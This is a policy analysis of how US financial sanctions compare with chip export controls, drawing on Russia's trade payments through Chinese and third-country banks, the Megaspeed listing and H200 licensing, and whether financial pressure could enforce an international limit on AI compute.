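Until June 2024, payments for much of Russia's trade with China went through VTB's Shanghai branch. The United States then sanctioned the branch, and the Bank of China and other state institutions stopped working with it. Small Chinese banks near the Russian border took over some of the payments. They have few links to global finance, so the threat of losing dollar accounts does little to deter them. But according to OSW, they lacked the resources to handle payments on the scale Russia needed.

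Other importers paid through agents, often companies in third countries with no formal link to Russia. The agent took the importer's money and paid the Chinese supplier from its own account, so the supplier's bank saw an ordinary foreign customer. Press reports in 2024 put the commission at up to about 6%. This adds little to the costs of a weapons maker already paying several times the normal price, though it is significant for a clothing importer with thin profits.

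Russian companies also used netting, which lets them settle debts without sending money across the border. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company 100 million yuan, and a Russian importer owes a Chinese electronics seller the same amount. The payments go like this:

1. The refinery pays the electronics seller 100 million yuan inside China.
2. The importer pays the oil company the equivalent in rubles inside Russia.

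Each bank handles only a domestic payment, which doesn't have to mention the other country. Such schemes used money that Russian energy exporters had earned abroad and helped imports return to the previous year's level by the third quarter of 2024, according to Re: Russia (2024).

Western governments have since sanctioned some of the smaller banks. In January 2025, the United States blocked Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan, accusing it of helping a Russian bank evade sanctions. The United States doesn't seem to have cut off any Chinese-owned bank under the 2023 order. The European Union went further in July 2025, when it banned transactions with two rural banks in the Chinese border cities of Heihe and Suifenhe. China responded by sanctioning two Lithuanian banks. The EU ban probably did little direct damage to the rural banks, which had little business in Europe. In July 2026, EU countries agreed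 on a further package with new financial restrictions, according to the Ukrainian government (2026).

Payments remain difficult, as the Sberbank executive's complaint about unexplained rejections in June 2026 suggests, but the difficulty no longer keeps overall trade from growing. China's exports to Russia fell in 2025, then grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026).

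Researchers disagree about how far Russia's imports of sensitive goods have fallen. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that secondary sanctions mostly moved the trade from one country to another. Turkey's sales fell, for example, while India's rose. The paper also finds that Russia's total imports of these goods largely recovered within a year of the invasion. The KSE researchers find that imports of high-priority goods never returned to their prewar level. The two probably count different goods, since CSIS puts Russia's sensitive imports at several billion dollars a month, while Aris reports $12.5 billion a year, or about $1 billion a month, for the high-priority list.

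### Bank pressure or export controls?

Export controls had already reduced Russia's imports before the December order put pressure on foreign banks. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to compare goods that Western countries had banned with goods they hadn't. Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. Other countries replaced part of the loss, so Russia's total imports of those goods fell by only 27% through 2023.

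The timing of the drop in early 2024 points more clearly to pressure on the banks. Payments failed for clothing and cars as well as electronics, which new chip controls wouldn't explain. Demand in Russia was strong and the ruble had gained value in real terms, which should have increased imports. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the US executive orders held imports down.

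Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* separates the effect of financial sanctions from that of export controls more carefully. It uses transaction records to study trade after Western governments removed Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022. The first round of removals reduced Russia's imports from the EU and the United States by about 24%, on top of the effect of export controls. China's exports to Russia fell by less than 5%, and the growing use of yuan helped limit the damage to trade with non-Western countries. The 2023 order could also deter banks from handling yuan, so it may have had a larger effect on trade with China.

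Fear of sanctions can reduce trade even where no ban applies. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) examines products that at least one Western country had banned but others still allowed. Sellers in the countries without a ban also cut their shipments, apparently because they expected one. Sanctions imposed after April 2022, and the threat of more, reduced Russia's imports by about $36 billion in 2022 and 2023. About two-thirds of that loss was in goods that the supplying country had not banned. The data end in December 2023, but the banks' refusal of lawful payments in 2024 is consistent with the same fear of sanctions.

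No published study seems to isolate the effect of the December 2023 order on Russia's chip imports. A good study would compare chip suppliers that used large Chinese banks with those that used small border banks, before and after the order. It would need individual customs records, but those available to researchers are incomplete after 2023. The evidence doesn't support an exact claim about chips, but the order very probably disrupted Russian imports for several months and may have helped keep China's sales of high-priority goods below their peak.

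### What carries over to AI chips

Most of Russia's high-priority imports are cheap goods that many companies can make. Chinese-made substitutes made up about 60% of these imports in 2023, according to *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025). AI chips differ from these goods in several ways that matter to a bank.

| | Russia's high-priority imports | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
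| Size of payment | At most $12,500 on average | About $450,000 for one H200 server; over $2 billion for some deliveries |
| Makers | Many, for most types of goods | A few, led by Nvidia |
| Chinese substitutes | Often available | Huawei and others, in limited supply |
| Effect of paying four times the price | Small if the part is a minor share of a weapon's cost | Hardware for a one-gigawatt center would rise from $30 billion to $120 billion |
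| Customer's value to a Chinese bank | Usually low | High if the customer is a large Chinese company |

A bank that charged 0.5% would earn $10 million on a $2 billion payment, so it could afford to check what the payment was for. It would have less reason to refuse all electronics trade, so honest importers would suffer less. An order on AI chips could also be narrower than the widened Russian order, because the Treasury could name specific types of server. The legal wording is easy to reuse. In May 2026, the United States put the same bank provision into a new order on Cuba, according to CSIS.

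The threat would probably work best on banks in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where resellers buy chips for Chinese customers. Like the Indian banks, they could protect a large dollar business by giving up a small part of their trade. The threat would also reach some payments in yuan or ringgit that don't pass through American banks.

But large orders would also make it easier to copy Russia's use of small border banks. Those banks struggled with Russian trade because it involved so many payments. A Chinese AI company might need only a few dozen, which one small bank with no dollar accounts could handle if the seller accepted payment from it. Nvidia would have good reason to refuse, but a reseller in Malaysia might accept. A Chinese internet company could also pay the reseller with money it had earned abroad, much as Russian importers used the oil companies' foreign earnings,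 so no bank in China would have to send the payment.

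## Do financial sanctions add to chip export controls or repeat them?

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department's BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted the listing for months and was frustrated that the decision belonged to Commerce, which "has the pen", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). Treasury can impose sanctions itself through OFAC, but it doesn't seem to have sanctioned Megaspeed.

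The Entity List was the natural choice for a company that might order more Nvidia servers, because a listing stops the sale. It may also make spare parts harder to get, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). But it doesn't take away Megaspeed's existing servers or close its dollar accounts. Sanctions mostly repeat export controls while a known seller still has the chips, and add more once the seller has delivered them.

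### How US rules reach chips made abroad

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so it may seem odd that Washington can control a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. It does so through the *foreign direct product rule*. A foreign-made item falls under US export rules if it meets two conditions:

1. It comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does.
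2. It is a type of item that the rule covers, or is going to a country or customer that the rule covers.

Advanced AI chips meet both conditions. TSMC's plants use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and engineers design the chips with American software. If a British company designs a chip, TSMC makes it and a Malaysian firm buys it in ringgit, the chip can therefore need a US license even though no American company or bank took part in the sale. The November 2026 rule on AI chips keeps this provision's worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster.

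American parts inside a foreign product can also bring it under US rules. Normally this happens only if controlled American parts exceed a set share of the product's value, usually 25%. The November rule removes that threshold for American AI chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

The dollar gives OFAC a similar reach over foreigners, but a buyer can switch currencies much more easily than TSMC can replace its machines. Both systems are weak against customers who hide their identity. In 2024, it emerged that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched those in Huawei's AI processors. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in certain countries.

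### The two systems compared

| | Export controls | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| What they act on | Goods, software and technology | Property, payments and nearly all other dealings |
| Whom they bind | Anyone who handles a covered item, in any country | US persons, and foreigners who cause them to break the rules |
| Evidence needed to list a company | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a threat | Reason to believe that the company meets the criteria in a presidential order |
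| Speed once officials agree | Immediate for new shipments | Immediate for new payments and money in US banks |
| Agency | BIS (Commerce), which checks many cases itself | OFAC, which relies heavily on banks' own checks |
| Getting off the list | A petition that every voting agency must accept | A petition to OFAC, or a lawsuit |
| Main cost to others | Lost sales for suppliers | Frozen money and broken contracts for lenders, suppliers and customers |

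The evidence for an Entity List addition can be thin. BIS (Commerce) listed Megaspeed and the other six companies over a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

OFAC can also act without the proof a criminal trial requires, but its targets have a better chance in court than the targets of export controls, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies. In 2021, a judge suspended a ban on American investment in the phone maker Xiaomi after finding the Pentagon's evidence of military ties too weak.

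Politics can delay a listing far longer than procedure does. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide on additions together, and Commerce leads. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that White House and intelligence officials had pressed for action on Megaspeed since the fall of 2025. Their sources say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick about it in the Situation Room. By mid-November 2026, the department had not added anyone to the list for more than a year, and it acted only after a public scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed.

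OFAC doesn't need such a committee vote, but it does need a presidential order that covers the target. Existing orders don't clearly allow it to sanction a company for renting out chips or passing them on. The White House could also hold back sanctions to protect a trade truce, as it held back the listing.

Money and staff are a bigger problem for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had $191 million for fiscal 2025. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but Congress would still have to pass the bill. Even with more money, BIS couldn't quickly replace experienced staff. The Wire China describes a steady exodus of employees since the start of 2025 and cites a report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on slowing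 China's technological progress.

OFAC has only a few hundred staff, but thousands of banks check payments against its sanctions list at their own expense. Adding a company to the list can therefore stop its transfers in many countries within hours. Exporters also check their customers, but once a server reaches a warehouse in Johor, nobody routinely checks where it goes next.

A company can get off the Entity List quickly if it is useful and cooperative, while removal from OFAC's list usually takes much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that a removal request takes about 15 hours to prepare. Arrow Electronics, an American distributor with businesses in China, won approval to resume normal trade ten days after it took action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”*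 (2025).

Blocking a large company can also cause unintended damage. In April 2018, OFAC blocked the Russian aluminum producer Rusal, and world aluminum prices rose by more than a fifth within weeks. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to wind down their dealings with the company. It lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main shareholder gave up control.

### Which cases need financial sanctions?

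Export controls are enough when the target needs chips from a seller that will obey the law. In April 2018, the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken the terms of its settlement over Iran. Within a month, ZTE said it had stopped its main operations, although no bank had frozen its money. It paid another $1 billion to have the ban lifted.

**Once the goods have shipped**, a seller can withhold only repairs, software and future orders. If Megaspeed rented out all 136,000 of its Nvidia chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each, it would collect almost $3 billion a year. Blocking sanctions could cut off any rent paid in dollars, but Alibaba could still pay in yuan, so the chips might keep running. Prosecutors can sometimes reach the money without sanctions. In the Super Micro case, Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, and two Taiwanese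 bank accounts are frozen, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

When a buyer hides behind resellers, OFAC's 50 percent rule gives sanctions an advantage over export controls only if a blocked company owns the reseller. In most of the smuggling cases, the buyer and the reseller had no ownership link.

**When the computing is rented**, sanctions used to fill a large gap in export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, wrote in May that BIS (Commerce) could restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip licenses, but historically had not done so. The November rule has since closed most of that gap. The main exception is rental inside the United States, which Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably also use. Blocking sanctions would forbid those rentals at once.

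**When the target is a building or its power supply**, export controls cover only part of the project. Megaspeed now needs a license for anything subject to US export rules, which can include an American generator as well as a GPU. It can still hire a Malaysian builder, buy local electricity and borrow from an American fund to pay for both. Blocking sanctions would force the American fund to withdraw.

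Neither financial sanctions nor chip export controls do much when a Chinese company buys Huawei chips with yuan. Controls on chip-making tools can limit how many chips Huawei gets, but their effect may weaken over time. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's all-out effort to end its dependence on foreign suppliers and argues that export restrictions alone are inadequate.

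### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List generally restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could order through a subsidiary with a different name. That month, BIS (Commerce) tried to give the list the main advantage of OFAC's system with an affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. It was due to return on November 9, 2026, but the bureau extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, so it is not in force. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's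 *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

In the Megaspeed listing, officials had to name the parent company, Swiftdata, and its subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand one by one. With the affiliates rule in force, listing Swiftdata alone would probably have covered them all and any subsidiary it set up later. The seventh company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, would still have needed its own entry because it belongs to Alibaba.

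Even a revived affiliates rule would be narrower than OFAC's. Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, could probably still buy servers inside the United States, because a domestic sale isn't an export. OFAC's rule covers domestic sales too. For now, sanctions do add to export controls here, although Beijing would probably object to them at least as strongly as it did to the affiliates rule.

### The H200 decision

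On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. The same day, the Justice Department revealed the Hao Global case, in which smugglers had ordered 1,600 H200s, among other chips. A rule published in January 2026 let officials review license applications for these sales case by case instead of refusing them by default.

By May 11, the Commerce Department's BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). At $450,000 per eight-chip server, all the approved chips would cost about $49 billion. The approved total is about 550 times the number of H200s that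 the smugglers had ordered.

Nvidia made only "limited shipments" and has since stopped them, despite the approvals. Bessent said on November 13 that Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", which seems to rule out the H200. A week later, he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

A bank would struggle to apply a financial sanction based on a rule that changes this often. It would have been right to worry about a payment from Tencent for H200s in November 2025, but by May 2026 the same payment could have been for a sale the government had approved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the H200 licenses, together with Congress's growing interest in restricting remote access, had "sent mixed signals" about what Washington wanted.

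The Treasury could avoid part of this problem by sanctioning only people who trade in chips without a required license. Hsu lied about where his chips were going, and the later change in policy didn't excuse that. But the export rules would still determine whom such a sanction covered, and banks would still need to see the license.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule that limits rented computing also contains the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is interim, so it applies now, but the public can comment until January 19 and officials may still change it.

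Four of the countries are obvious choices, given the smuggling cases and the number of Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia. Officials haven't explained why they included Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the reason is a data-center project for TikTok at the port of Pecém.

This rule reduces the need for sanctions because officials can now refuse the first shipment. They can also extend it to other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This resembles the threat of secondary sanctions, but it would restrict access to American goods and customers instead of dollars.

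The exemption for buyers with American headquarters is the weak point, though bank records could help expose a company's real owners. An agency that has been losing staff also has to review all the new license applications.

### Why didn't Washington block Huawei?

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 but has never placed it under blocking sanctions. Reuters reported in December 2019 that the White House had considered cutting Huawei off from the American banking system earlier that year but had shelved the idea.

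Cost probably explains much of the decision. Huawei was buying about $11 billion of American parts and services a year, and phone companies around the world, including small carriers in rural America, depended on its equipment. The Commerce Department gave these companies a temporary license to keep their networks running and extended it until August 2020. Under blocking sanctions, OFAC would have needed much broader exceptions, because without them a foreign phone company couldn't have paid Huawei in dollars for repairs.

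Export licenses also let officials adjust the pressure. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, mainly for less sensitive goods. It also used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced chips. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, so export controls did serious harm without a bank freeze.

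Huawei's recovery strengthens the argument that Washington should have gone further. The company is subject to the securities-only sanctions, but these have little effect because its employees own its shares. Senator Tom Cotton and other Republicans have proposed imposing blocking sanctions on Huawei and similar companies. These would have made it much harder for Huawei to do business abroad, but they might have done little to reduce its chip production, since its factories, suppliers and banks are increasingly Chinese.

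### Using both

Elina Ribakova and Benjamin Hilgenstock, economists who study Russia's imports, have argued that banks should help enforce export controls as they help catch money launderers. Russia's experience partly supports this view, since pressure on banks disrupted trade that export controls had failed to stop. Financial sanctions also help when the department that runs export controls is slow to act. If the president had issued a suitable order, the Treasury could have acted against Megaspeed while Commerce hesitated.

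Sanctions would burden honest companies too. A server exporter already has to classify its chips, check each customer and ask about Chinese owners, and sanctions would add another set of checks with different ownership rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposes ways to keep the existing burden manageable, because the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that penalties are rising as government training slows. Small resellers, which can't hire more lawyers as easily as big manufacturers can, may stop exporting.

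Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary, made a broader objection in a 2016 speech, warning that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar and make sanctions weaker when they mattered most. Blocking a few chip smugglers carries little of that risk, and most of them have no legitimate trade worth protecting. The risk would be much larger with Alibaba or Tencent, because their customers and suppliers in many countries would have a reason to arrange payments without American banks. If Nvidia was already refusing to sell to such a company, the United States would be taking that risk mainly to stop the company from renting computing power, borrowing money and buying chips from resellers.

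## Could financial pressure enforce an international limit on AI?

The sanctions and export controls described so far serve American policy. An international limit on AI would need several governments to agree on what to forbid and what happens to a country that breaks the rules. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but they have written much more about counting chips than about tracking or freezing money.

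### What the proposals say about money

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect a country that trains forbidden models or builds unauthorized data centers. One is financial intelligence. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and governments would compare the results with customs data. Unlike inspections, this wouldn't need the suspected country's permission. They cite FinCEN's system of suspicious activity reports as a precedent, since one report helped expose an international bribery scheme in the early 2010s. They name shell companies as the obvious way to evade this monitoring. They discuss the method in only a few short paragraphs and leave penalties to future work.

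*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two list financial intelligence: the one by Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, and six include satellite surveillance.

Financial penalties get more attention in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored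 facility. Money comes up in three places:

- Members may not fund prohibited research anywhere.
- If the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, finds a violation, it can "call for sanctions".
- Before a member turns to sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, it should normally try economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

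The draft has 15 articles and long notes on inspections, but it doesn't specify whose assets to freeze, which banks would have to act or who would compensate lenders. In a separate post about countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of those countries' AI services and rewarding members with access to the coalition's computing.

The draft's hardware limit would be very hard to enforce through banks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a bank would have to spot a payment no larger than the price of one or two servers. Banks would have a better chance of finding larger hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data center satellites can reliably detect uses about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the same price, those chips would cost more than $300 million. Payment records could therefore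 help find sites slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably, as long as the buyer hadn't split the order among many resellers.

Some writers doubt that penalties matter much. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper, argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough". In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects violations to lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under other treaties. But he thinks great powers would face only minor material consequences and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

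### How much compute would a sanctioned developer keep?

Finke cites 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt site, and about four months as the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Freezing a construction loan therefore reduces next year's compute but doesn't affect the chips already running.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s on the day sanctions begin and had planned to double that number every year. If a tenth of its chips fail or wear out each year, it would have needed to buy 110,000 chips in the first year and 220,000 in the second. If the original 100,000 chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, together they perform about 2.1 × 10^24 calculations a day. A frontier-scale training run of 10^26 calculations would take them 47 days.

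| Purchases after sanctions | Chips after one year | Length of a 10^26 run | Chips after two years | Length of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 200,000 | 23 days | 400,000 | 12 days |
| Fall by half | 145,000 | 32 days | About 240,000 | 19 days |
| Stop | 90,000 | 52 days | 81,000 | 58 days |

Even if sanctions stopped all chip purchases for two years, the run would take only 11 days longer if started then than if started when the sanctions began. If sanctions only halved purchases, the run would take less than half the original time after two years. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 calculations would take 11 hours at the start and 14 hours after two years without new chips.

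The result depends on how quickly chips wear out. If a lack of spare parts raised losses to 30% a year, 49,000 chips would be left after two years. The larger run would then take longer, about three months, but would still be easily feasible. The calculation also assumes that the developer stops serving customers and uses every chip for training, which a company might refuse to do but a government could order.

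Better software also weakens sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years the remaining 81,000 chips could do work that would have needed about 730,000 at the start. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

Sanctions look more useful for keeping a developer from winning a race than for enforcing a treaty that bans training above a fixed size. After two years without purchases, a sanctioned developer would have a fifth of the chips it had planned, and a rival that started with the same number and kept doubling its stock would have about five times as many as the sanctioned developer. But the treaty has to prevent any training run above the limit, and the chips the developer has already installed are enough for such a run.

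### Whether the threat could still deter

The threat of financial sanctions can deter a country from cheating even if the sanctions would work too slowly to stop it, provided the country expects to lose more than it gains. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the decision whether to cheat on a pause like the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind the other would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development when the pause began. Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that started cheating two years in would need only 5.7 months. Freezing loans for new data centers would usually take longer than that to have any effect.

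The penalty in Gan's model isn't financial. A country that catches the other cheating restarts its own development, and the two race. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for getting away with cheating and 1.0 for racing. These numbers are illustrative, but they show what sanctions could add. If a country caught cheating also had to pay a penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter it would be:

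chance needed = (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0 + penalty)

The threshold is 32% without a penalty and 26% with sanctions that reduce the cheater's payoff by 0.5, a fifth of the value of cooperating. The penalty therefore reduces the monitoring needed, which helps because each country in the model will pay only a limited amount for it. Gan finds that the agreement can hold only while the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond, a condition that fails after about 19 months. With the penalty, 5.4 months would be enough, so the agreement could last more than two years.

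This assumes that the other country would impose the sanctions and that doing so would cost it nothing. Neither is likely between the United States and China, which trade heavily with each other.

### When the violator controls the sanctions

If an American developer broke the limit with the US government's approval, OFAC would have no reason to act. No other country has a tool equivalent to dollar sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China. American companies own most of the rest.

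Foreign governments could block few of an American developer's payments, because it mostly pays American cloud companies through American banks. Gulf funds could withdraw their investments, and Europe could freeze the developer's assets there, but American lenders could probably replace much of the money. Cutting off supplies would be a more serious threat. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold TSMC's chips, though Taiwan would be very reluctant because it relies on American military support.

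The MIRI draft doesn't solve this problem. It requires consensus on the Executive Council to inspect a suspected site, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centers. If the Council also needed consensus to call for sanctions, each country could block sanctions against itself.

Governments might enforce a limit by pledging something valuable in advance that they would lose if they broke it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses mechanisms that would automatically disable a country's assets, including financial infrastructure, if it broke a commitment. A simpler version would be a cash deposit, held in a third country, that a government would forfeit for a violation. The deposit would have to be huge. American cloud companies invest many times $10 billion every year, so a deposit of that size would hardly affect a government's decision to break the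 limit. A government that planned to cheat might also find an excuse to withdraw the money first.

Financial pressure on a third country would be strongest if the United States and China both enforced the agreement. A buyer cut off from dollars can switch to yuan only while Chinese banks are willing to handle the payments. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Such a country would struggle to pay for chips in either currency, and the two governments could also block most chip shipments to it.

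### The UN measures on North Korea

Governments have already agreed on financial measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The measures target what officials call *proliferation financing*, which *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026) defines as using funds or financial services to acquire or develop such weapons or related materials.

The Security Council first ordered financial sanctions against North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Every UN member must freeze the assets of the people and companies on a UN list. A committee of all 15 Council members decides by consensus whom to add, so any one of them can keep a name off the list. From 2009, a Panel of Experts supplied much of the evidence. It collected shipping documents, company records and information from governments, and published most of its findings.

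In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority. The United States, China and Russia all have vetoes, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws the lesson for AI that countries with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

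The measures hurt North Korea. Its exports to China fell by more than 80% in 2018, after the Council banned its coal, seafood and textile exports and China largely complied. But North Korea has tested five more nuclear weapons since the first sanctions, and it found other sources of money. The panel investigated cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that brought in about $3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing another $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop the weapons program.

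An AI developer would be easier to pressure than North Korea in one respect, because few countries can make advanced chips, while North Korea built its bombs largely with its own materials and engineers. But $1.5 billion in stolen money would buy about 27,000 H200 chips if someone were willing to sell them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It can't freeze an account or fine a bank. Its members, which include the United States and China, agree on standards by consensus, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to put them into national law. Experts from other countries review how well each has done this. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious. A 2021 study published by the International Monetary Fund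 estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Researchers have suggested the Task Force as a model for AI since at least 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* listed it among bodies that check whether countries follow agreed standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Heim and colleagues to coordinate oversight of compute in the same way. The model's main attraction is that it wouldn't need a formal treaty. Countries could agree, for example, to make cloud companies identify their customers, and then inspect one another's enforcement.

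The Task Force's standard on proliferation finance is much narrower than its name suggests. It requires countries to freeze the assets of people on the UN's lists "without delay", ideally within hours. The Task Force doesn't choose the names or judge the evidence against them. Under the existing standard, banks would have nobody to block unless the UN made a list of AI violators.

Its record is also poor. The Task Force reported in June 2025 that only 16% of the countries it had reviewed were highly or substantially effective in this area. Many had passed the laws, but their banks checked little beyond the names on the list. Peer pressure works best on small countries that need foreign banks. It would be much harder to put the United States or China on a grey list, because either could block the consensus needed to list it.

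### How China could respond

China's main legal defense is its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021. It lets the government freeze the property of foreigners who help design or carry out sanctions against China, bar them from the country and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. It also forbids anyone to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue for damages in Chinese courts. Rules issued in March 2025 clarify that the property the government can freeze includes bank deposits, shares and intellectual property.

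If OFAC blocked Alibaba and ordered banks to freeze its dollars, a British bank with branches in New York and Shanghai would break US law by releasing the money and could break Chinese law by freezing it. Most banks would probably obey Washington to keep their access to dollars, but they might lobby hard against the sanctions beforehand. The Chinese law protects Chinese targets, so it gave Chinese banks no reason to keep serving Russian customers when the banks pulled back in 2024.

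Control over minerals gives Beijing more leverage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. In April 2025, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and electronics. Some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks. In October 2025, China announced wider rules that would have covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips.

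China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, as part of its trade truce with the United States. It has extended its suspension for 16 American entities, but it is unclear whether it has also extended the one for the October rules. The truce left the April licensing system in place, so China can still slow shipments without passing a new law.

Retaliation would be a problem even under an agreement China had signed. The MIRI draft forbids reprisals against justified "Protective Actions", its term for steps such as sabotage and seizure. It treats economic sanctions as something to try before those steps, so read literally, the ban on reprisals would not stop a sanctioned member from retaliating.

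### A trigger, proof and a way back

Governments would need to agree in advance on what triggers sanctions, and they are far from doing so. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only one of the international AI instruments it reviews is legally binding. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue with Washington as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the American side had issued no matching statement.

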